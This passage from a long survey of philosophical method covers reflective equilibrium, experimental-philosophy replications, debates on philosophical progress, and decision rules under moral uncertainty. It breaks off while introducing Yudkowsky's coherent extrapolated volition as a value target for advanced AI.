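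So far Ines has changed the principle each time, and she could do so again by adding extra blame for bad results. But the only difference between the drivers is that a child ran out in front of one of them, which neither could control. She also reads about experiments published in 1988 by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, in which people thought worse of a medical decision if they knew it had turned out badly. This gives her a reason to distrust her first reaction. She replaces the judgment that the second driver deserves more blame with a similar one, that he owes the child's family a debt that the first driver doesn't owe anyone.

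She still isn't finished, because carelessness may come from a temperament that nobody chooses. If people deserve no blame for what they can't control, perhaps nobody deserves blame for anything. Whether she accepts that conclusion or limits her principle will depend on what she thinks about free will.

An equilibrium is called narrow if it only fits principles to initial judgments. Ines was looking for a wide one when she brought in psychology and free will. Norman Daniels, an American philosopher who did much to develop the wide version, wanted considered judgments, principles and background theories all to agree, and he required the background theories to have some independent support. The experiments on medical decisions have such support, because they don't rely on anybody's opinion of the drivers or the poisoner. But if Ines believed luck can't affect blame only because the poisoner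 seemed so blameworthy, that belief would add nothing to the support her principle already had from the poisoner.

Critics have often complained that reflective equilibrium is too vague to assess. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun respond with a formal model in which an agent has a set of commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. The model shows that the method can be stated consistently, which was in doubt, but anyone who uses the method still has to supply the commitments.

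### Different equilibria, and coherent mistakes

Tom starts with the same judgments as Ines. When he reaches the conflict over the drivers, he is more confident that killing a child makes a difference than he is of any claim about luck, so he adds the extra blame for bad results. His views are now as consistent as hers. Critics ask how the method can justify both sets of views, and some conclude that it makes justification relative to whoever uses it.

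The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that a conscientious search for equilibrium doesn't automatically justify the result. Ines and Tom should return to the step where they diverged and check whether either made a mistake. Tom, for example, may not know about the experiments on medical decisions. If neither can find fault with the other's steps, Scanlon thinks we should say that both views are equally justified, and he doesn't consider this relativism. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it leaves Ines and Tom without a shared answer, and a judge still has to choose one sentence for the second driver.

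The same thing can happen to one person. Had Ines thought about luck before she thought about the child, she might have reached a different conclusion. Rawls accepted that the course of reflection can affect its outcome, and he set the problem aside by calling the method "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. Realists who hope that the method will lead to such truths cannot do the same. They need a way to tell good courses of reflection from bad ones, and the method does not provide one.

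Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think a moral belief is more credible because someone starts out confident of it. Making such beliefs coherent might only produce a coherent fiction. A person unshakeably convinced that random killing is a duty could make the rest of his views consistent with that belief.

In the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Daniels presented the method as an account of justification, not of truth. Someone who has tested her views against many cases and arguments is usually better justified than someone who hasn't, even if both are wrong. Defenders add that we can't rule out the killer's conviction in advance without relying on moral views of our own, and that a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism will also reach bad conclusions by following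 scientific procedure.

Reflective equilibrium is only partly comparable to science. An experiment can contradict a scientist's theory whatever she thinks of the theory, but in reflective equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a principle or theory has no effect unless it convinces the person reflecting. So the method depends heavily on the quality of people's judgments.

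Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian, thinks many of those judgments are poor evidence. Most people would divert a runaway trolley to save five people even though this would kill one, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer suggests that evolution gave us strong feelings about killing at close range, and none about killing by switching a track. Defenders of the wide method say that anyone convinced by this explanation can use it to revise their judgments. Singer replies that a method that can accommodate every criticism is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely agrees, but points out that the method rules out treating one class of judgments as settled before reflection begins, or leaving another class out altogether.

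### Testing judgments about cases

Since about 2000, experimental philosophers have tested whether people agree about the cases that philosophers rely on. One of the most famous comes from a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Edmund Gettier. Many philosophers had thought that knowledge was justified true belief. Gettier described people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck, and nearly every philosopher agreed that these people lacked knowledge.

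In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published a study of how students at Rutgers University judged a case of this kind. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. About 26% of the 66 students with Western backgrounds said he really knows, compared with about 57% of the 23 with East Asian backgrounds and about 61% of the 23 with backgrounds in the Indian subcontinent. If that difference was real, philosophers had mistaken the judgments of their own culture for facts about knowledge.

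Later studies did not find this difference. The original result was always fragile, because each of the two smaller groups had only 23 people. In 2013 Jennifer Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar reported no difference between ethnic groups in how people judged Gettier cases. In 2015 Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, and separately Hamid Seyedsayamdost, published attempts to repeat the Buick experiment itself, and they also found no difference. Edouard Machery and a large group of colleagues then tested Gettier cases in 23 countries and 17 languages, and found that people widely shared Gettier's judgment.

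Joshua Knobe, an experimental philosopher at Yale, has argued that philosophical intuitions in general vary surprisingly little between groups. Stich and Machery have answered with a long list of studies that did find differences. Complete agreement would mean that philosophers are not relying on a local habit, but it would not show that a judgment is correct, since everyone might make the same mistake.

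The results on the order in which cases are presented are more troubling for philosophers. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral cases to more than 300 professional philosophers, and to larger groups of other academics and people outside universities. In their 2012 results, the order of the cases changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'. One of the topics was moral luck, which divided Ines and Tom. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, even though those principles were supposed to correct their judgments.

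In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers would do better with time to think. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. They also tested the effect of describing the same medical programme by how many people it would save or by how many would die. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

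The encyclopedia replies that people who know about these effects can compensate for them. But people can know that the order of two cases matters without knowing which order brings out the better judgment. The safest course would be to give the cases to different people in different orders and rely only on judgments that stay the same. Philosophers would then have fewer judgments to work with, and might have none they could rely on for the cases they most wanted to settle.

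Some of these findings are more robust than the one about Gettier cases. Florian Cova and many collaborators tried to repeat 40 studies in experimental philosophy from 2003 to 2015, and reported in 2018 that about 70% held up. In a similar project in psychology three years earlier, fewer than half did. Studies in experimental philosophy can show that a judgment is unstable or limited to certain groups, but they can't establish what should replace it.

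### How much progress?

Peter van Inwagen, an American metaphysician, wrote in 2004 that philosophers agree on almost no thesis, apart from negative ones. Physicists also disagree about current research, but they share a large body of settled theory. Eric Dietrich went further in his 2011 paper "There Is No Progress in Philosophy". He imagined Aristotle visiting a modern university, where the physics lectures would astonish him but he could soon join in the philosophy lectures.

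For Chalmers, in *Why Isn’t There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), it is obvious that there has been some progress, and the interesting question is why there hasn't been more. He measures progress on the big questions, such as free will and the principles of morality, by how far the whole field has converged on true answers. To measure agreement, he suggests a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

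α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose chance alone would make half of all pairs of people disagree on a yes-or-no question. If a field splits 60–40, 48% of pairs disagree and α is 0.04. If the split then shifts to 90–10, 18% disagree and α rises to 0.64. Philosophers' current split of 62 to 26 on moral realism gives an α of about 0.17, if we leave out everyone who gave another answer.

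Nobody has surveys from 1809 or 1909, so Chalmers compares two lists of problems. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900, and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and have come close on almost none. This is a rough test, since Hilbert picked problems for mathematicians to work on and Russell was writing an introduction for beginners. But the gap is so large that fairer lists would probably not close it.

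Chalmers thinks the immediate reason is that philosophers can almost always deny a premise without giving up much. For example, everybody accepts the proofs of the theorems about expected utility, but people who side with Allais deny the sure-thing principle and lose little by doing so. Philosophical arguments therefore tend to make disagreement more sophisticated, as each side learns what else it has to believe. When Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone accepts, most of the examples, like Gettier's, were arguments against a specific view.

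Rapaport (1982), in *Unsolvable Problems and Philosophical Progress*, had already taken a more optimistic view of the same situation. He argued that every solution, even in mathematics, has the form "if we accept these assumptions, this is the answer". For example, the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. On this view, philosophers have solved many problems, and differ from mathematicians only in that fewer people accept their assumptions. But someone who has to choose under uncertainty also needs to know whether to accept the assumptions.

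Daniel Stoljar, an Australian philosopher, defends what he calls reasonable optimism in *Philosophical Progress* (2017). He says pessimists confuse topics with questions. Philosophers have discussed the relation between mind and body for centuries, but their questions about it have changed, often because they answered the earlier ones. Descartes wondered how a mere machine could use language or reason, whereas philosophers now ask why physical processes should come with any experience at all. Because the topic is the same, these questions can look like a single unsolved problem, which helps explain why Aristotle would feel at home in the lecture room. Chalmers's complaint still stands, because people can answer many questions on a topic and still be far from agreeing on the one that drew them to it.

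Another defence is that philosophy's successes end up in other disciplines. Physics, psychology, linguistics and economics all grew out of it. Once people find a reliable way to answer some group of questions, they start a new discipline, and philosophers keep the questions that have no such method. Something like this has happened to the foundations of rationality. Statisticians teach Bayes' rule and economists teach expected utility, while philosophers work on how to choose a prior and how to resolve Newcomb's problem.

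Chalmers accepts much of this, but he points out that the new sciences often left the biggest questions unanswered. Psychologists, for example, have not explained how mind and body are related. The history also doesn't explain why some questions are so much harder than others. He considers several further explanations, including that there is no fact to find, that people use words differently, and that philosophical claims are too far from any data. Each fits some cases, but he concludes that nobody has a full explanation yet.

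Persson, in *The Fundamental Problem of Philosophy*, thinks the lack of agreement is built into philosophy. Scientists can leave their deepest assumptions to philosophers, but philosophers have nobody to pass theirs on to, so their arguments always run out of support somewhere. He accepts that they draw ever finer distinctions and counts this as progress of a kind. But each distinction also creates more positions to choose between, and our shared intuitions are too coarse to settle the choice. He suspects that philosophers then choose according to personality. If he is right, Ines and Tom may have disagreed about the drivers because of temperament.

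Van Inwagen has suggested that people may not be intelligent enough to answer the big questions. He argues that some level of ability must be enough, and that the lack of progress suggests we are not far above it. It would be a coincidence if we were only just at that level, so we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that we seem to be only just clever enough for a huge range of questions in science and mathematics, so the coincidence would not be so strange. Neither argument is strong, because nobody knows how to measure the difficulty of an unanswered question.

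Some philosophers would rather change the aim of philosophy. Shan (2022) reports in *The unexamined philosophy is not worth doing* that the philosopher Helen Beebee wants philosophers to give up on knowledge and look for equilibria that "can withstand examination". Baumberger and Brun recall that Lewis had already described finding out what equilibria there are as philosophers' common task. Shan himself thinks that philosophy can do without a concept of progress, because it has had many successes. Chalmers calls giving up on answers a lowering of sights. Even so, a map of the defensible positions is valuable because it shows people what each position would commit them to, although they still have to choose among them.

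### Philosophy as one more science

Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, denies that philosophy has or needs a special method. Philosophers call this view anti-exceptionalism, and Chen (2022) summarises and largely shares it in *Philosophy as a Cognitive Enterprise*. For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought their subject was language or concepts. Williamson thinks they were mistaken. A philosopher who asks what time is wants to know about time, as a physicist does, not about the word "time".

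Williamson is not troubled that philosophers work in armchairs, since mathematicians mostly do too, and nobody concludes that mathematics isn't a science. Philosophers use deduction to work out what follows from a theory. They use abduction to choose between theories, preferring the one that best explains the evidence and favoring theories that are simple and informative. Williamson thinks they should not expect laws without exceptions, and that they make progress by building better models, much as biologists learn about foxes and rabbits from simplified models of predators and prey. The coin-tossing agents of decision theory are models of this kind.

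In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) Williamson also argued that thought experiments require no special faculty of intuition. People constantly judge what would have happened in other circumstances, such as that a ball would have rolled into the road if the fence hadn't been there. They use the same ability to judge that someone in Bob's position would not know what car Jill drives. Experimental philosophers therefore can't dismiss all judgments about cases without dismissing much everyday knowledge. They can still show that particular judgments are unreliable, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did.

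Williamson has since become more critical of how his colleagues use such judgments. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), he argues that many of these judgments come from heuristics, quick ways of judging that usually work but sometimes fail. Philosophers who treat every such judgment as data end up with complicated theories that fit the errors too, like a statistician who draws a wavy line through every point on a noisy graph. By this standard, Tom should worry about the clause he added to save his judgment about the drivers. Williamson advises philosophers to give more weight to simplicity and to be readier to conclude that an apparent counterexample is a mistake. His 2025 essay collection, *Good as Usual*, extends anti-exceptionalism to values and norms.

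If Williamson is right, philosophers have no missing method to discover, and the foundational questions are hard in the same way as difficult scientific questions. His view fits the history of the fields that split off from philosophy, since it implies they never had a sharp boundary to cross. It has more trouble explaining Chalmers's comparison with mathematicians, who also work without experiments yet nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct. Williamson can point to smaller results, and he has said that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964. Chalmers agrees, but notes that little of this knowledge answers the big questions.

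Abduction faces a further difficulty when the question is what rationality requires. Philosophers who use abduction prefer simpler theories, but Solomonoff's definition of simplicity depended on an arbitrary choice of computer. A philosopher who chooses a prior because it belongs to the simplest good theory already relies on a view about which theories deserve more trust before the evidence is in, which is very close to having a prior. Williamson could answer that scientists do well without first agreeing on what simplicity is, but scientists can usually collect more data until the difference stops mattering. No experiment will show how much simplicity is worth giving up to keep a judgment about Newcomb's problem, so two philosophers who weigh simplicity differently can disagree indefinitely.

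## Acting while unsure which theory is right, from 2000

Two philosophers who disagree about how much simplicity matters may never settle the question, but both still have to act. Since about 2000, several philosophers have argued that people in this position can act well by dividing their confidence among the theories they take seriously and choosing the act that does best on the whole. Uncertainty about which theory of morality or rationality is correct, as distinct from uncertainty about facts, is called normative uncertainty.

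Catholic theologians argued in the sixteenth century about what to do when Church authorities disagreed on a moral question. Modern philosophers mostly neglected the subject. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) count their *Moral Uncertainty* as only the second modern book on it, after one that the American philosopher Ted Lockhart published in 2000.

### Averaging over theories

Their main proposal is to treat doubt about morality as expected utility theory treats doubt about facts. Write p_i for a person's credence in theory i, meaning how strongly she believes it on a scale from 0 to 1. Write CW_i(a) for the choiceworthiness of act a on that theory, meaning how strong the reasons for the act are if the theory is correct. The act's expected choiceworthiness is

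EC(a) = Σ p_i · CW_i(a)

and she should choose the act for which this total is highest.

Ruth runs a school canteen and has to serve either chicken curry or lentil curry. She is 90% confident in a theory on which animals don't matter morally. On that theory chicken scores 10 and lentils 8, because the children like chicken a little better. She gives the other 10% to a theory on which the suffering of farmed chickens matters a lot, so chicken scores −50 and lentils 0.

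- chicken: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4
- lentils: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2

She should serve lentils, although she thinks that chicken is probably the better choice.

Sometimes the best act by this standard is one the chooser knows to be wrong. In a case from *Moral Uncertainty*, a doctor called Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give the woman 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, and splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, but its expected choiceworthiness is 73.5, against 50 for either of the other options. Giving the whole vial to either patient does seem reckless.

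An example from MacAskill and colleagues suggests that doubt about morality should work like doubt about facts. Someone would never eat a person but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd. It can make sense to give moral claims probabilities even if moral truths could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but for someone who hasn't worked it out, 10 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7.

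The method even seems to help people who suspect that nothing matters. If error theory, which says that nothing matters, gives every act the same score, it adds the same amount to every total and never affects the choice. Someone who thinks error theory is 90% likely could then decide using the theories that make up the other 10%. Jacob Ross, an American philosopher, argued along these lines in 2006. This works only if error theory gives all acts equal scores, because if it gives them no scores, the sum is missing a term.

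Expressivists have a different difficulty, which is to explain what attitude a person has when she is 70% sure that cruelty is wrong, and how it differs from being certain that cruelty is mildly wrong. MacAskill and colleagues consider moral uncertainty a serious problem for such views, though an expressivist could equally count the difficulty against the method.

### Putting theories on one scale

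Ruth's answer depends on the second theory's scores of −50 for chicken and 0 for lentils. If we multiply those scores by 0.2, chicken scores −10 and lentils still score 0. Chicken then totals 9 − 1 = 8 and lentils still total 7.2, so she should serve chicken. The same is true for any multiplier below 0.36. This rescaling preserves every comparison within the second theory, whose scores, like Savage's utilities, have no natural unit. On that theory, harming ten chickens may be ten times as bad as harming one, but we can't infer from this how the harm compares with disappointing a child on the first theory. Sepielli (2009) discusses this as the Problem of Value Difference Comparison in *What to do when you don't know what to do*.

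The problem is easy to solve for some pairs of theories. Susan's two views count the woman's welfare in the same way and differ only about the chimpanzee's, so she can use the woman's welfare as a common unit. It is much harder to compare a theory on which lying is the worst offence with one on which only pain matters.

Lockhart suggested that the best available act should get the same score on every theory, and that the worst should get the same lower score. For Ruth, the gap between the two curries is then equally large on both theories, so she should serve chicken. In any choice between two acts, his proposal favors the act that is better on the more probable theory, even if the choice is trivial on that theory and a matter of life and death on the other.

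MacAskill and colleagues think that comparisons between theories are often meaningful. When a comparison isn't, they would rescale the theories so that each one's scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. If Ruth did this for the two curries alone, she would get Lockhart's result again. She could instead include a wide range of acts, so that a choice could be trivial on one theory and grave on another, but then the answer would depend on which acts she included.

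Once theories share a scale, a very improbable one can determine the choice, a problem known as fanaticism. Suppose Ruth gives one chance in a million to a theory on which serving chicken scores minus a billion. That theory takes 1,000 points off the total for chicken, far more than anything else in the sum. If the score were minus infinity, any credence above zero would be enough to outweigh everything else. Expected utility theory has the same trouble with tiny chances of enormous prizes, but anyone can invent a moral theory with higher stakes, and Ruth can't run an experiment to rule it out. Rescaling by variance would limit the influence of such theories only if they don't already share a scale with the rest.

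### Favourites, votes and parliaments

Someone who doubts that theories share a scale can look for a rule that doesn't need one. The simplest is to follow the theory she finds most probable. MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue against this rule in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, saying that a chooser should consider both how probable each theory is and how much is at stake on it.

Following one's favourite theory can also lead to different actions depending on how one counts theories. Suppose a woman can save ten people by killing one. She is 60% confident in utilitarianism, on which she should do whatever produces the most welfare, and 40% confident in a theory that forbids the killing. By this rule she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. The theory that forbids the killing is now her favourite, so by the same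 rule she should not kill, although both versions of utilitarianism still support killing.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to repair the rule. They count two versions as one theory if the chooser is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who is 98% sure that benefits to worse-off people matter more. She isn't sure how much more, so she divides the 98% among 98 versions, giving 1% to each, and these versions differ in a few rare cases. Her favourite single theory is then utilitarianism, at 2%, and she has to follow it even where all 98 versions oppose it.

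Susan could instead choose the act most likely to be right, however she counts the theories. But she knows that splitting the drug is not right on either view, so she could never choose it under this rule.

MacAskill (2016), in *Normative uncertainty as a voting problem*, compares the theories to voters. For theories that only rank acts, he and his colleagues favour the Borda count. An act gets one point for each act ranked below it, and each theory's points are weighted by its credence. In Susan's case, all three options would get exactly one point, because the rankings don't show how close splitting comes to being best on both views.

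Adding an act that neither theory ranks first can also change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose a theory with 60% credence ranks X above Y, and one with 40% ranks Y above X, so X wins. Now add an act Z, which the first theory ranks last and the second ranks between Y and X. X gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points and Y gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so Y wins.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested a moral parliament, in which each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain. Utilitarians might concede on lying in exchange for more spending on malaria nets. Each delegate judges trades by the standards of her own theory, so the parliament needs no common scale. A theory with one delegate in a million has little power. But the outcome depends on the rules for bargaining and voting, which someone has to choose.

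### Hedging between decision theories

MacAskill also applied the averaging method to Newcomb's problem, in his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), and in a paper, *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016). Suppose the chooser has credence p in evidential decision theory and 1 − p in causal decision theory. With the usual payoffs and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one box is better by $979,000 on the evidential theory, and two boxes are better by $1,000 on the causal one. One box therefore comes out ahead when

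979,000 × p > 1,000 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above about 0.1%. Even a committed two-boxer may find it hard to be that sure.

The calculation assumes both theories measure value in the same units. MacAskill has a good reason to think they do, because in most choices an act is evidence only for what it causes, so the two theories agree and we can use those choices to line up their scales. The calculation also leaves out every other decision theory and assumes each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. MacAskill, however, would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $1 million. For him, with a perfect predictor, the stakes are only about 99 to 1, and he would need a credence of just over 1%.

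MacAskill thinks that people already hedge in this way without noticing. In one case, the closed box may hold a wish that would save a million children, and the open box holds a stick of gum. He thinks taking both boxes would clearly be a mistake. In a second case, the open box holds one such wish, and the closed box holds either another wish and some gum or nothing. Here he thinks leaving the open box behind would clearly be a mistake. The two problems have the same structure and differ only in the stakes on each theory. Nozick had noticed in the 1990s that changing the stakes has this effect.

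If the open box holds $10 and the closed box holds $20 or nothing, the stakes are equal. MacAskill used to consider himself "a stark-raving one-boxer", but he feels almost no pull towards taking one box in this case. He concludes that the usual attraction of taking one box is weak evidence for evidential decision theory, since even a small credence in that theory would produce it. The inference is reasonable given his reactions, but not everyone shares them. Some causal theorists he spoke to stuck to their theory in a similar case with very high stakes.

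In *The evidentialist's wager*, MacAskill et al. (2021) argue that an altruist should often follow the evidential theory even if she doubts it. If many people reason as she does, her choice is evidence about theirs, so under the evidential theory everything they would achieve counts too, whereas under the causal theory only her own effects count. Suppose the $10 and $20 go to charity, and 99 other people face the same boxes and choose as she does. The credence in the evidential theory that she needs to justify taking one box then falls from 50% to about 1%. With enough such people, almost any credence would be enough, so the argument has the same structure as fanaticism.

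### Rules for choosing rules

Ruth may also doubt that she should maximise expected choiceworthiness, perhaps because she thinks there is some chance that she should follow her favourite theory instead. She then needs a rule for choosing between rules, and she can doubt that one too. In *Should you look before you leap*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Sepielli imagines an adviser who offers a rule for handling uncertainty, and then a further rule for people who are uncertain about the first. The two rules can conflict, and it is hard to see which one the adviser should tell people to follow.

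Disputes between decision theories can recur when a chooser weighs the theories by her credence in each. In MacAskill's example, Sophie has 51% credence in evidential decision theory and 49% in causal decision theory. Taking one box is worth 2 million lives on either theory, while taking both is worth 1 million on the evidential theory and 3 million on the causal one. Averaged using her current credences, taking both is worth 1.98 million, so she should take one. But she regards her choice as evidence about which theory is correct, and taking both would make her 60% confident in the causal theory. With those credences, taking both is worth 2.2 million. To decide which credences to use, she has to side with either causal or evidential reasoning.

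In another of MacAskill's cases, going up a level never settles the choice. A chooser has credence 18/23 in a rule that averages scores and 5/23 in a more cautious rule that averages their square roots. Act A scores 1 on the first rule and 0 on the second, while act B scores 0 and 4. If she averages the scores, B wins by 20/23 to 18/23. If she averages the square roots, A wins by 18/23 to 10/23, a margin four times as large. She therefore faces the same problem one level up with the acts swapped, and they swap back at the next level. MacAskill accepts that in such a case there is no fact about which act is most rational.

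He and his colleagues suggest following the rule at the first level where the chooser has no doubts. Nobody can hold infinitely many doubts, so in practice there will be such a level, if only because she has never thought about it. This gives her an answer but not much reason to trust it, since thinking a little longer might make her doubt that rule too.

Sepielli (2014), in *What to do when you don't know what to do when you...*, discusses Solomon, who has to decide whether to jail a murderer. Solomon thinks retribution is probably justified but isn't sure, so an expert on moral uncertainty advises him to let the man go. Solomon disagrees with the expert about how to handle such doubts and jails the murderer. Sepielli's solution is to make rationality relative to a level. Freeing the man is more rational given Solomon's doubts about retribution, and jailing him is more rational given what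 Solomon believes about handling those doubts. These two claims are consistent, but Solomon can act on only one of them.

A third response is mathematical. Trammell (2021) proves in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* that the levels converge under certain conditions. Suppose two rules give an act scores of 0 and 10, two rules for combining those scores give 4 and 6, and the rules at the next level give 4.9 and 5.1. If this continues, the act's score settles at 5, although the chooser never became certain of any rule. Trammell's conditions are too weak to pick out any particular decision theory. But they require choiceworthiness to come in amounts and not just rankings, so someone who takes ranked voting seriously may not meet them. The chooser whose acts keep swapping must break at least one condition, since her scores never settle.

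In *Metanormative regress*, Tarsney (2024) argues that the regress forces us to accept at least one norm that applies to people whatever they believe. He thinks this can be a norm of rationality about how to act on one's moral beliefs, so people can still hedge between moral theories. If he is right, they can't hedge about that norm itself, so someone has to get it right.

### Whether doubt should change what we do

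Sepielli acknowledges in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* that he and others have presumed that what is right depends, in some sense, on how probable various moral views are. The philosopher Brian Weatherson rejects this and thinks people should do what the correct moral theory requires, whether or not they believe it. The regress seems to support his view, because if some norm must apply even to people who doubt it, that norm could be morality itself.

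Weatherson's main argument concerns motives. He thinks good people care about their friends and about keeping their promises, not about rightness as such. Ruth is fairly sure that chickens don't count, so if she serves lentils to be safe, her motive is mostly to avoid doing wrong, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Weatherson calls this motive a fetish. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a decent person can care about both, and that someone who didn't mind learning she had acted wrongly would be missing something. Weatherson also allows that people may avoid an act because it might be cowardly. But they can be unsure whether courage matters more than kindness, so he hasn't removed the need to choose under uncertainty.

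Weatherson's other example is about self-interest. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows he won't enjoy the art, but he thinks there is a small chance that seeing beautiful things is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues point out that Bob could do something more enjoyable with the time. If he had two equally easy routes and one passed beautiful buildings, they say, he should take that one. This is plausible, but it only shows that doubt can decide between options that are otherwise equal, whereas the method requires a two-boxer to let a small credence outweigh a real loss.

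Newcomb's problem also differs from Susan's in a way that favours Weatherson. Curing a chimpanzee is worth more if chimpanzees matter, but the contents of the boxes are not worth more if evidential decision theory is correct. A causal theorist who hedges gives up $1,000 for a chance of having chosen rationally. If she wants money and has no separate wish to be rational, it is hard to see why she should make that trade.

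### What the method leaves to be settled

The method does make some disagreements less urgent. On the original scale, Ruth should serve lentils as long as her credence in the second theory is above about 4%, so she needn't decide whether it is 5% or 50%. If the children liked both curries equally, any credence above zero would be enough, and she wouldn't need the scale either. There are probably many such cases, where choosing one option sacrifices little and guards against a serious wrong.

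Elsewhere the result depends on the credences, and the method doesn't supply them. MacAskill and colleagues give reasons for being less certain. In the studies they cite, people who said they were 98% sure of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Those findings may persuade Ruth to lower her 90%, but they don't determine by how much. She still needs a prior over moral theories, and evidence will do less to correct it than it would to correct a prior about a coin.

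Bad credences can make hedging worse than not hedging. Weatherson's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery although he is convinced that this is wrong. If Huck had followed his credences, he would presumably have turned Jim in. MacAskill and colleagues say that we can judge separately how well a person's choices fit his beliefs and whether those beliefs are true. That distinction is sensible, but it does not prevent the harm that acting on false moral beliefs can cause.

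Finding out which theory is true can be worth a great deal by the method's own arithmetic. MacAskill imagines a foundation that can either prevent 1.5 million deaths from malaria or spare a billion chickens from factory farms. Its director is 99% sure that chickens have no moral value, and puts the remaining 1% on the view that sparing one is worth a tenth of a human life. Sparing the chickens is then worth 1 million lives on average, so she should choose malaria. If she could learn the truth first, there would be a 1% chance that she would switch and gain the equivalent of 98.5 million more lives. The knowledge is therefore worth 985,000 lives on average, almost two-thirds of what she expected to achieve without it. Actual research in moral philosophy can't give her certainty, so it is worth less, and how much less depends on how likely it is to move her credences towards the truth.

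## Defining the right values by what people would want on reflection, 2004–2024

A foundation director might be unsure whether chickens matter. On one family of theories, the answer depends on her idealised values, which are what she would value after learning more and reflecting longer under good conditions. Chickens matter, for her, if she would care about them after learning the relevant facts and thinking clearly for long enough. Since 2004, several people who work on AI have suggested telling a machine to find out what people would want on reflection. Its makers would then not have to answer the moral questions themselves.

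### Improved versions of ourselves

The philosopher Roderick Firth gave an early version of the theory in 1952. He thought to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's situation, has no personal stake or attachments, judges consistently and is otherwise a normal human being. This description contains no moral terms, so we could in principle find out what is right by working out how such a person would react. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently.

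Peter Railton, another American philosopher, applied the idea to a person's own good in 1986. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew everything about his condition and made no mistakes in reasoning, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids. The improved Lonnie has to advise the actual one, not just say what he would like for himself, because their needs can differ. For example, a traveller who knew everything wouldn't need a guidebook but would want his uninformed self to buy one.

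The Australian philosopher Michael Smith extended the theory to morality in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, which requires true beliefs and a coherent set of desires. He also claimed that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, on his account there are no moral reasons of the kind people argue about. He was hopeful about such agreement because moral argument has often produced it, but past agreement among people who share a culture is weak evidence about what everyone would want after full reflection.

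In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone should prefer the wishes a person would have if she were calm and well informed to the ones she has now. We trust the person with the best watch to tell us the time because there is a correct time and her watch is likely to show it. But if things are valuable only because someone would want them, there is no independent correct answer for calm, well-informed people to get closer to. Critics suspect that philosophers choose whichever idealised conditions give the answers they already believe. Dale Dorsey replies that theories which base a person's good on her attitudes require some idealisation by their nature, though not the kind most of their defenders use.

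Lonnie's case suggests an easier reply. He wants milk because he wants to feel better, so correcting his mistake serves a desire he already has. This reply works for mistakes about how to get what we want, but it doesn't help much with someone who wants incompatible things and has to decide which to give up.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a theory of this kind as the goal for a machine far more capable than any person. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small American research group working on making advanced AI safe. In his first example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. Extrapolating it means working out what Fred would choose if he were better placed to choose.

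The AI would do this for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, as Fred would if he learned where the diamond is, and if they thought faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.

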